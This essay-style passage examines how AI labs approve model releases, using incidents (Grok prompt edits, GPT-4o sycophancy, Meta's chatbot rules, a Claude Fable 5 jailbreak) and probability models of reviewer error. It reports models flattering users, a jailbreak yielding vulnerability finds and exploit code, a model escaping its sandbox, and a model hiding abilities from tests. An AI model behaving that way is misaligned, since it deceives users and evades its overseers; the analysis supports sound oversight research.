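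Culture turned out to be a poor explanation for the earlier prompt change, or at least a poor safeguard against another. At about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, this time directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's existing code review, in which colleagues examine a change before it goes live.

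As far as anyone outside xAI knows, only the people who made these changes saw them beforehand. A central panel would not have helped, because someone who evades a colleague's review can evade a committee's too, and a committee that had to approve every edit would delay urgent repairs. The remedy is a release system that rejects any edit until another person, who can be on the same team, has recorded an approval.

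After the May incident, xAI promised additional checks on employees' changes and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change. Newsday quoted some of the published prompts, which instructed Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Publishing the prompts makes changes easier to spot, but if a change is already live, it is already affecting the users who spot it.

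*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that xAI changed Grok's instructions again in July so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased. Grok then gave racist responses and xAI reversed the changes, according to The Decoder (2025). This case is harder to classify than the February and May changes, which xAI blamed on individuals acting without permission, because the company appears to have intended the July wording. If so, the failure lay in what xAI tested or in what it was willing to approve. xAI could have tested the new wording on a few hundred provocative questions before using it, but the public record does not make clear what testing it did.

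### The GPT-4o update and the test nobody had written

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went through a review. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term user feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a much fuller account, including what reviewers had seen.

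The fault came from how OpenAI trained the model. Its reinforcement learning combined scores from several sources, known as reward signals. OpenAI tried several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

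OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, so this was not a case in which each team examined its own part and nobody looked at the whole. The review had several stages:

- Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat, along with personality.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety tests looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and for bad answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide.
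- A small number of ChatGPT users received the new model in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the launch process. The automated results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test.

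The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just added to training. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well in a test that counts approval, so the favourable result did not show whether the model was more helpful or more flattering. Training and the test shared this error, so a larger test would not have removed it. The reviewers needed a measure that flattery could not improve, such as whether the model still corrected a user who was wrong.

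A central panel and a team lead would have received the same reassuring scores. Moving the approval from one to the other would have changed little unless it also brought in one of the researchers who already studied emotional reliance.

### Doubts that OpenAI overruled

OpenAI's decision-makers also heard from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. These testers did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these impressions, despite the good test scores and the A/B results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Neither account names the person who made it.

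The rules also favoured a launch, because a poor result on OpenAI's tests for hallucination (stating invented facts) or deception did not directly block a release. OpenAI used these tests mostly to track progress. A tester's vague worry about personality was therefore not grounds for refusing a release under this process.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and realised by Sunday that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The quick reversal limited the harm and was possible only because OpenAI still controlled the model and had kept the old version ready.

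Whether the testers should have prevailed depends on how often they have such doubts. OpenAI has not published the figures, but suppose that four of every 100 updates are harmful, and that testers feel uneasy about 20 of the 100, including three of the four harmful ones. An update that worries them then has a 15% chance of being harmful, compared with about 1% for the rest, so their unease is informative. But if OpenAI blocked every update that made a tester uneasy, it would hold back 17 sound updates to stop three harmful ones.

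Given figures like these, the sensible response to a vague doubt is a short delay to investigate it. Letting testers impose that delay would probably have helped in April 2025, because they were the ones who had noticed something. They would not need a permanent veto. A distant panel could use the same power only if the testers' impressions reached it intact, and a remark like "felt slightly off" is easily lost beside a page of good scores.

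OpenAI's promised changes mostly follow this reasoning. It said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and block launches over problems such as deception and personality, based on testers' judgement even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and, in some cases, to try new models first on volunteers. OpenAI did not specify in these promises who would weigh the testers' judgement against the numbers, which was the decision that went wrong.

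Microsoft may have had a plainer warning before it launched the Bing chatbot in 2023. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft launched it anyway. OpenAI knew the model best, but Microsoft controlled the product and the launch date. The joint board was supposed to bring that knowledge and control together. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed, so the chatbot may have had both formal approval and a warning from OpenAI.

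Competition made such warnings easier to overrule. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Microsoft and Google became more willing to take risks with the ethical guidelines they had developed over years, according to a New York Times report that drew on 15 current and former employees and internal documents and was reproduced by Communications Today. The finding applies to both central panels and teams, since both worked for the competing companies.

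### Meta's chatbot rules, which everyone approved

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when building and training the company's chatbots. One passage said it was acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Global News, which carried the Reuters report, said Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them.

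Anyone who read that sentence could have objected to it without running a test or interpreting an ambiguous score. Meta later called its inclusion an error. In a letter, Senator Markey's office found that inexplicable, given how many people had approved the document, and pointed out that the standards repeatedly used hypothetical conversations with children as examples.

This could have happened in at least two ways. Several approvers may never have read the passage, because each read only the part that concerned their department or trusted the others to have read the rest. Or they may have read it and thought it acceptable, for instance because they were concentrating on where the law drew the line. The first explanation would mean that fewer people at Meta reviewed the passage than signed off on it, and the second that the reviewers shared an assumption. Meta's description of the passage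 as an error fits the first better, but a company would probably say that in either case.

Involving more departments would not have protected against either problem. Neither would a central panel, because a group with lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist is already close to what most people would design as one. A child-safety specialist who was told to find the most harmful thing in the document, and held responsible for missing it, would have had a better chance. So would a trial in which staff read aloud the conversations that would result from a dozen of the permitted examples.

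The case also bears on tiered review, in which teams approve their own routine work under common rules. A mistake in those rules can affect every team's releases instead of just one, and a team that checks its chatbot against the rules will find that it complies. The rules therefore deserve more scrutiny than most of the releases they govern.

### Claude Fable 5, withdrawn by government order

The largest withdrawal of 2026 is also the hardest to judge. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real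 time, so it suspended both models for everyone. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit the vulnerability.

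In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic was certain that narrower jailbreaks would exist and had said so publicly at launch. It relied on several layers of defence to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and on monitoring to detect them.

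One of those layers consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or replies that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This safety margin means that someone who gets slightly past a classifier reaches material that was unlikely to do harm. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique reached only material within this margin.

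Whether the release was a miss depends on whether that is right. Anthropic found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the order was a false alarm that deprived a very large number of people of a useful model. The comparison with other models is persuasive because it is specific and others can repeat it. However, nearly all the detail comes from the company whose product the government had stopped, and its account changed. On 12 June, Anthropic described the findings as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June account also mentioned the exploit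 code.

This case most resembles those in which everyone approved, except that Anthropic had considered the weakness and openly accepted it. Organizing the internal review differently would probably not have changed the outcome. More testers might have found Amazon's technique first, but Anthropic expected that somebody would always find another. Anthropic and the government had not agreed before launch on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Government testers had examined the safeguards, but this did not bind the officials who could issue an order.

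Anthropic's changes address this gap. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, according to Anthropic's tests. The company also promised government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and set up a team to watch for reported jailbreaks around the clock.

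Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. If Anthropic was right that the original danger was small, users are having more harmless requests blocked for little safety benefit.

### Why these cases give no catch rate

The failures have something in common besides their causes: in nearly every case, outsiders played a large part in exposing them.

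| Case | Kind of failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 test in India, 2022** | Bypass | Insiders' accounts to journalists, later a trial |
| **Bing chatbot, 2023** | Warning reportedly overruled | Users' conversations and press reports |
| **Grok, February and May 2025** | Bypass | Grok's public answers and users who read the prompt |
| **GPT-4o, April 2025** | Evidence never gathered, then doubts overruled | Users' reactions and OpenAI's monitoring |
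| **Grok, July 2025** | Unclear | Complaints from users |
| **Meta's chatbot rules, 2025** | Everyone approved | Reuters' reporting |
| **Claude Fable 5, 2026** | Known weakness accepted; whether it was a failure is disputed | A report by Amazon's researchers |

A review's catch rate is the share of dangerous releases that it stops. The table cannot be used to calculate this rate because it contains only misses and disputed cases. Two labs with six public failures each would look the same from outside, even if reviewers at one had quietly stopped four other dangerous releases (a catch rate of 40%) and reviewers at the other had stopped 54 (90%).

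The public seldom learns about the problems that safety review catches. Murati's intervention over GPT-4 Turbo would count as a successful defence of the review, and the public heard her describe it only because Musk sued. Labs sometimes disclose such cases themselves, as OpenAI did with the model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub, but they choose which ones.

The list of misses is also incomplete, and it over-represents faults in what models say and how they say it, compared with the severe dangers for which the labs built their frameworks. Users notice flattery or racist remarks within days and post screenshots. If a model gave a competent attacker useful help, there might be no visible trace, and the attacker would have no reason to mention it. The cases cannot show whether central or distributed review misses more, because nobody knows how many releases of similar difficulty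 each arrangement handled correctly.

How much a company discloses also distorts the comparison. Outsiders know that testers had doubts about GPT-4o because OpenAI published a second account of the failure. OpenAI did not mention those doubts in its first account, and someone who had read only that one would have classed the failure as a flaw in training and testing, without knowing that anyone had decided to go ahead despite a warning.

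## How many approvals to require

If a lab assumes an error rate for each reviewer, it can use basic probability to calculate how many misses and false alarms to expect under any approval rule. It can do this even though public failures don't show how often a review catches dangerous releases.

Suppose a lab considers 1,000 releases, of which 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. Each reviewer catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented because nobody outside the labs knows the real ones. A single reviewer would let through 4 dangerous releases and block 98 safe ones.

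### Both must approve, or either may

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) studied how an organisation's structure combines the errors of the people in it. They mainly compared markets with state bureaucracies, but thought the analysis also applied inside large companies. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several units can approve a project, even if another has rejected it.

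Let m be the chance that a reviewer misses a dangerous release (0.2 here) and f the chance that a reviewer blocks a safe one (0.1). Assume for now that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

If two reviewers must both approve, a dangerous release gets through only when both miss it. The chance of that is m², or 4%, so on average 0.8 of the 20 dangerous releases get through. The chance that neither reviewer blocks a safe release is (1 − f)², or 81%, so the lab blocks the other 19% of its safe releases, about 186.

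If one reviewer's approval is enough, the lab stops a dangerous release only when both reviewers catch it. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − (1 − m)², or 36%, so 7.2 dangerous releases get through. But the lab blocks a safe release only when both reviewers object. The chance of that is f², or 1%, so the lab blocks about 10 safe releases.

The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, which in this example happens for 6.4 dangerous releases and 176.4 safe ones. A hierarchy blocks all of these and a polyarchy approves them all, so requiring both approvals prevents 6.4 misses but adds about 176 false alarms, or about 28 for each miss prevented. The lab should require both if it would rather hold back 28 safe releases than let one dangerous release through. That would make sense for models that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for small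 changes to a chatbot's tone.

A central panel can use either rule, and so can the teams. If only the one team that owns a release can approve it, distributed review has the error rates of a single reviewer.

A review system becomes a polyarchy if people who are refused can ask another reviewer. With five attempts, each with a different reviewer, more than 13 of the 20 dangerous releases would get through. A lab can guard against this by showing every reviewer the earlier refusals. Sah and Stiglitz point out that units that label rejected projects can apply a different standard to them, though labelling takes resources.

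They also show that letting any one person veto a project gives the same result as requiring everyone to approve it. If ten people can each stop a release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly stopping a safe one, they will stop about 65% of safe releases. Giving this many people the power to stop a release is practical only if they use it rarely or if someone can quickly lift a mistaken stop.

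### A majority of three

A lab can also require only some of its reviewers to approve. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general formula for a committee of n members in which at least k must approve. If each member has a chance p of approving, the chance that exactly j members approve is C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members from n. Adding this up for every j from k to n gives the chance that the committee approves.

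If two of three reviewers must approve, a dangerous release gets through when exactly two reviewers miss it or all three do. The chance of this is 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 10.4%, or about 2.1 of the 20 dangerous releases. Replacing m with f gives a false alarm rate of 2.8%, or about 27 safe releases blocked.

| Rule | Dangerous releases let through | Safe releases blocked | Individual reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
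| **One reviewer** | 4 | 98 | 1,000 |
| **Both of two** | 0.8 | 186 | 1,886 |
| **Either of two** | 7.2 | 10 | 1,114 |
| **Two of three** | 2.1 | 27 | 2,183 |
| **All three** | 0.2 | 266 | 2,681 |

The final column assumes that reviewers work one after another and stop once the outcome is certain. Under the majority rule, the third reviewer is needed only for the roughly 183 releases on which the first two disagree. The majority rule therefore takes only about 16% more work than requiring two approvals.

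A majority of three produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than one reviewer, because no single person's mistake can decide the outcome. If we ignore the time reviewers spend, it is the best rule in the table when one miss is as bad as about 3.5 to 124 false alarms. If a miss is worse than that, the lab should require all three approvals.

That limit depends on how common dangerous releases are. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best number of approvals rises as the mix of projects gets worse. If 100 of the 1,000 releases were dangerous instead of 20, requiring all three approvals would be best once a miss was as bad as about 23 false alarms. A lab can therefore sensibly require more approvals for kinds of release that are more often dangerous.

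They also find that a lab should require approval from at least half its reviewers if releasing everything unreviewed would do more harm than good and reviewers are more likely to miss a danger than to block something safe.

### Mistakes that reviewers share

The assumption that approvers err independently is a strong one. Two people who read the same report are likely to overlook the same omission, and extra approvers of OpenAI's GPT-4o update might well have missed it too.

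Suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a cause that affects both reviewers. Each still misses 4 of the 20 dangerous releases, but 2 of those are releases that both miss because of the shared cause. Each reviewer independently has a one-in-nine chance of missing any of the other 18, so both miss about 0.2 of them on average. Requiring two approvals therefore lets through about 2.2 dangerous releases, almost three times the 0.8 that the lab would expect if it assumed all misses were independent.

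In general, if s is the chance that a shared cause makes both reviewers miss a danger, the chance that both miss it is s + (m − s)²/(1 − s). Adding reviewers does not change the first term. A third required approval would reduce the misses only from 2.2 to 2.0, and a hundredth approval would barely change them.

With independent reviewers, by contrast, a large enough committee would make almost no mistakes. A majority vote in a committee of five would let through 1.2 dangerous releases and block 8 safe ones, and both numbers would keep falling as the committee grew. Sah and Stiglitz note that only the cost of evaluation then prevents perfect decisions. When reviewers share errors, accuracy has another limit, which spending more on the same kind of review does not remove.

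Giving the second reviewer different evidence can therefore be better than hiring a third. If a separate set of tests halved the shared misses, while each reviewer still caught 80% of dangers, two required approvals would let through about 1.5 dangerous releases, fewer than three reviewers would miss using the old evidence. To estimate how much their misses overlap, the lab could have reviewers judge the same known cases separately and count how often they miss the same ones.

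Making the same mistakes also has a small benefit when both reviewers must approve. If half their false alarms coincide, they block about 144 safe releases instead of 186.

### When another check makes things worse

Reviewers may also change how they work when they know somebody else will check the same release. Sah and Stiglitz predict this even for people doing their jobs properly. In their model, each reviewer sets a minimum score that a project must reach. A reviewer in a hierarchy can reasonably set it lower, since every project must also pass another level. In a polyarchy, nobody rechecks an approval and some projects reach a unit after another has rejected them, so the units set a higher minimum. Once reviewers adjust, a hierarchy may no longer reject more bad projects than a polyarchy.

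In the release example, if two reviewers must both approve and each catches only about 55% of dangers, together they catch no more than one careful reviewer. Each misses about 45%, so both miss roughly 0.45 × 0.45, or 20%, the same as the careful reviewer alone. If they catch any less, adding the second sign-off has increased the number of misses. If each still wrongly blocks 10% of safe releases, false alarms also rise from 98 to 186. If relaxing halves that rate to 5%, false alarms fall to about 96, and the two reviews together perform about as well as one careful review.

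Security guards may have the same problem. US nuclear facilities hurried to add guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could produce less security. One reason was "social shirking", in which people do less because they rely on others. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless.

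The same 15-point loss for each added person would do less harm in a small group of release reviewers. If a reviewer working alone catches 80% of dangers and all reviewers must approve a release, two or three reviewers would let through about 2.5 dangerous releases. Four would let through 3.6, and five would let through 6.6, which is more than a single reviewer would.

Bunn objects that results like these depend on invented numbers. He slightly changes the guard example, so that each extra guard removes 15% of the others' current effectiveness instead of 15 percentage points. The force then becomes far more effective than it ever does in Sagan's version and never collapses. If each extra guard removes only 5%, the force quickly becomes almost 100% effective.

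Extra colleagues might also make people work harder. Bunn cites guards at some US plants who said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned. They might stay and fight if there were more of them. A reviewer with doubts about a launch may likewise be more willing to object with an ally on the panel. Bunn found no public data on how strong any of these effects were among guards, and he proposed measuring them in mock attacks. Labs would also need experiments to measure how much reviewers slacken, because the 55% figure only shows how much slackening would cancel the benefit of a second approval.

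Sagan's other two reasons also apply to release reviews. A "common-mode error" is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once, and adding safeguards can introduce new such faults. Institutional Investor gives his example of an aircraft with two extra engines, which is less likely to lose all its power but more likely to have an engine explode and bring it down. In a lab, each additional reviewer with access to a model without its safeguards could leak it or have their password stolen.

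"Overcompensation" means taking more risks because the protection seems better. Developers might propose bolder releases if they trust two reviewers to catch any problem. With two good reviewers who make mistakes independently, dangerous proposals would have to rise fivefold, from 20 to 100, before 4 got through, which is as many as a single reviewer misses among the original 20. A much smaller rise would cancel the benefit of the second approval if the reviewers shared many of their mistakes.

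Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated guards on a computer and found support for two of the three mechanisms. Common-mode error could make extra guards counterproductive and shirking made them less efficient, but overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. A simulation can test whether the reasoning is consistent, but not how real guards behave. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argued that redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, had little relevance to nuclear security.

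### Specialists and the gaps between them

Labs can divide a review by subject, with one specialist for biology, another for cyberattacks and a third for models that act against instructions. A biological danger then gets only one qualified check, even if all three must sign off as in a three-level hierarchy, because the other two specialists are looking for other dangers.

Specialists should catch more dangers than generalists within their own fields. Suppose they catch 90% of the dangers there, but a share g of all dangers falls outside all their fields and nobody catches it. The specialists' overall catch rate is then 0.9 × (1 − g). A generalist panel that catches 80% of all dangers does better once g exceeds one-ninth (about 11%), which is just over 2 of the 20 dangerous releases in the example. If g were 25%, the specialists would let through an average of 6.5 dangerous releases, compared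 with 4 for the generalists.

Combinations of abilities easily fall into these gaps. For example, a biologist might decide that laboratory advice from the imaginary model Heron is harmless because Heron cannot order materials. The specialist in autonomous models might approve Heron's use of a web browser after considering only whether it could escape human control. Neither would have examined whether Heron could use the browser to order the materials. Gaps can also occur within a single subject. For example, OpenAI left research on emotional reliance out of its launch process for GPT-4o.

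Dividing the work can also raise the number of false alarms. Three specialists who each wrongly block 10% of safe releases would together block about 266, as many as three generalists who must all approve. The total would stay at 98 only if each specialist wrongly blocked no more than about 3.5%.

One remedy is to also require approval from a generalist, whose main job is to look for dangers the specialists have not covered. If the specialists let through 4 dangerous releases and the generalist catches 80% of those, 0.8 remain. But the generalist may well catch fewer than 80%, since dangers that fit no specialist's description are probably harder to recognise.

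### Bargaining, learning and delay

The members of Sah and Stiglitz's committees all want the same outcome and disagree only because they have different information. A head of product and a head of safety may want different things. One can accept a weaker safeguard on this release in return for more testing on the next. Their votes may then reveal little about how dangerous either thinks the release is. They can also agree to a smaller release or a delay, whereas the formulas allow only approval or refusal.

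In the model, committee members also tell each other only whether they approve. Real reviewers talk, and one who noticed an odd test result can change everyone's mind, which would make a panel better than the table suggests. But if members defer to whoever speaks first, a panel of three may be little better than one reviewer. Collecting written verdicts before the discussion would preserve independent judgements while letting reviewers share what they know.

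The error rates in the example also stay fixed, but reviewers can learn. A reviewer who finds out what a colleague caught may spot the same problem next time. Learning from false alarms is harder, because reviewers rarely find out whether a blocked release would have been harmless. Over time, this could make a panel more cautious without making it more accurate.

Delay depends on whether reviewers work in turn or at the same time. If each review takes three days, three reviewers working in turn need nine days to approve a release, while three working at the same time need three days. However, working at the same time takes 3,000 reviews for the 1,000 releases, because reviewers can't skip a release that a colleague has already rejected. Sah and Stiglitz note that sequential review saves evaluation costs but can lose value through waiting, especially in a race with competitors. For an urgent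 safety fix, the lab should usually have reviewers work at the same time, even though this takes more reviews.

Reviewers also differ in ability, and their ability depends on who chooses them. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A capable person at the top makes many good appointments, and by the same reasoning a poor one can do widespread damage. If a lab's chief executive picks the whole safety panel, the panel's quality similarly depends on that one person's ability.

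### Evidence from NASA and mutual funds

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) asked how far NASA's organisation was responsible for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Heimann extended Martin Landau's work on redundancy in public administration into a broader theory of what makes organisations reliable. As with a model release, managers can approve a dangerous shuttle launch or hold back a safe one.

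An extra approval adds little protection if the new reviewer shares the others' mistake, as the Challenger accident illustrates. Damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, had appeared on earlier flights, and NASA's engineers and managers had come to treat it as acceptable. However, a single accident cannot establish how often an approval structure fails, because the same organisation had also approved the shuttle's earlier, successful flights.

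Investment funds make enough decisions for their error rates to be compared. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) was the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's theory, using 153,457 decisions to buy shares by 609 American mutual funds. Csaszar sorted the funds into three groups using analysts' descriptions. The first group was 324 funds with one manager. In another 233, the managers decided together, which he treated as requiring unanimity. In the remaining 52, each manager bought shares independently.

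Buying a share that then did badly counted as an error of commission, the equivalent of a miss. Failing to buy one that did well counted as an error of omission, the equivalent of a false alarm. To make the funds comparable, Csaszar measured each fund's errors against those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the shares it could have bought.

The results matched the theory. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26 different shares a quarter, compared with 16 for the unanimous funds, and made more errors of commission and fewer of omission. Funds with one manager fell in between on both kinds of error, but their differences from the unanimous funds were too small to rule out chance.

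Requiring unanimity did not make the funds more accurate overall. Csaszar found that the two kinds of error added up to about the same total for all three structures, which was no better than picking shares at random. This makes sense because share prices are very hard to predict. A fund loses as much by missing a dollar of profit as by making a dollar of loss, but for an AI lab, one dangerous release may be far worse than one unnecessary refusal. Refusing more safe releases in order to stop more dangerous ones can therefore be worthwhile for a lab, even if the total number of errors stays the same.

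The effects were also small. Structure and the other factors in Csaszar's analysis together explained only 1% or 2% of the variation in errors. Structure had no detectable effect on decisions to sell, which managers told him were often semi-automatic. An approval rule probably matters little if people apply it without really deliberating.

The funds chose their own structures, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result, although Csaszar adjusted for their size, risk and type of investment. He excluded the fewer than 1% of funds that had a rule between one approval and unanimity, so his study provides no evidence on how a majority of three performs in practice.

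## Choosing reviewers whose judgments can be relied on

An approval rule can only combine reviewers' judgements, so if the reviewers can't tell dangerous releases from safe ones, requiring two or three of them to agree will not help much.

A panel's decisions are reliable to the extent that another panel would reach the same ones on the same evidence, and valid to the extent that they are right. A lab can measure reliability fairly easily by sending the same release to two panels. Measuring validity is harder, because the lab also has to know how dangerous the release was.

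When two panels reach opposite verdicts on the same release, one of them must be wrong, but they can also both be wrong when they agree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that choose papers by counting the references. The committees would agree, but not because they had found the best papers. Similarly, two safety panels that approve every model with test scores below a set mark would always agree, even about a model that had hidden its abilities during the tests.

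### Two committees judging the same papers

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from scientific conferences, journals and research funders, because they judge thousands of cases and can give the same case to several reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, randomly picked about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions and gave each to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

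*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment, which covered 882 papers at the 2021 conference. The reviewers did not know that a second committee was judging the same paper. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

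The organisers then showed the people who had run each committee what the other committee had written, and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, respondents called the paper borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Disagreement over borderline papers does little harm, but in some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Reviewers of a release most need to find hidden faults like these.

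NeurIPS reviewers also had to say whether each paper needed a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so the flags carried some information, but the committees disagreed about most of the flagged papers. Tiered review has a similar weakness if it relies on individual reviewers to notice which cases need a closer look.

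Research funders have found even less agreement among reviewers. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The reviewers did not agree on the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written comments. One of the researchers said that each reviewer was consistent, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

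That result may exaggerate the problem, because the study included only high-quality applications. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analysed 72 applications to another biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 means one reviewer's score is no help in predicting another's and 1 means complete agreement. When they looked only at the best applications, the estimates were low and sometimes zero. Across all 72, agreement was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. Reviewers may therefore be able to tell good proposals from bad ones but struggle to rank the good ones. A safety panel that sees only the hardest releases should expect its members to disagree often.

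*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) gives the broadest estimate of agreement between reviewers, combining 48 studies that covered 19,443 manuscripts. The average agreement between single reviewers was 0.34. Larger studies found less agreement, probably because small studies are easier to publish when their results look strong. Giving large studies more weight lowered the average to 0.23.

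### What averaging more reviewers achieves

A lab can make its scores more reliable by averaging the scores of several reviewers. Suppose each reviewer's score has one part that all reviewers share and another that is specific to that reviewer's view of that release. Let C be the variance of the shared part across releases, and E the variance of the specific part. The agreement between two reviewers is then r = C / (C + E).

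Averaging k reviewers leaves the shared part unchanged. If the peculiar parts are independent, it divides their variance by k. The agreement between the averages of two such panels is therefore:

R = C / (C + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It gives the following results for three starting levels of agreement:

| Agreement between single reviewers | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 12 |
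|---|---|---|---|
| **0.34** (journals, main estimate) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| **0.23** (journals, large studies given more weight) | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| **0.08** (NIH proposals) | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The bottom row matches the results of Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*. They had 412 scientists each review three of 48 NIH proposals. They estimated that three reviewers would reach a reliability of 0.2 and 12 would reach 0.5, which they considered a reasonable minimum. All 48 proposals eventually won funding, half of them only after revision, so the narrow range of quality may have lowered these reliability estimates too.

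Any mistake that all the reviewers make is part of C in the formula, so it counts as agreement. If shared mistakes made up half of C, two very large panels would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would correlate at only about 0.71 with the real danger.

Reviewers can reach this sort of agreement by relying on easy cues. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the quality of the scientist leading the project. They suspected that reviewers were counting publications and past grants. Different people can arrive at the same count even if it is a poor guide to merit. Release reviewers could agree for similar reasons, by trusting a team with a good reputation or counting the tests it had run.

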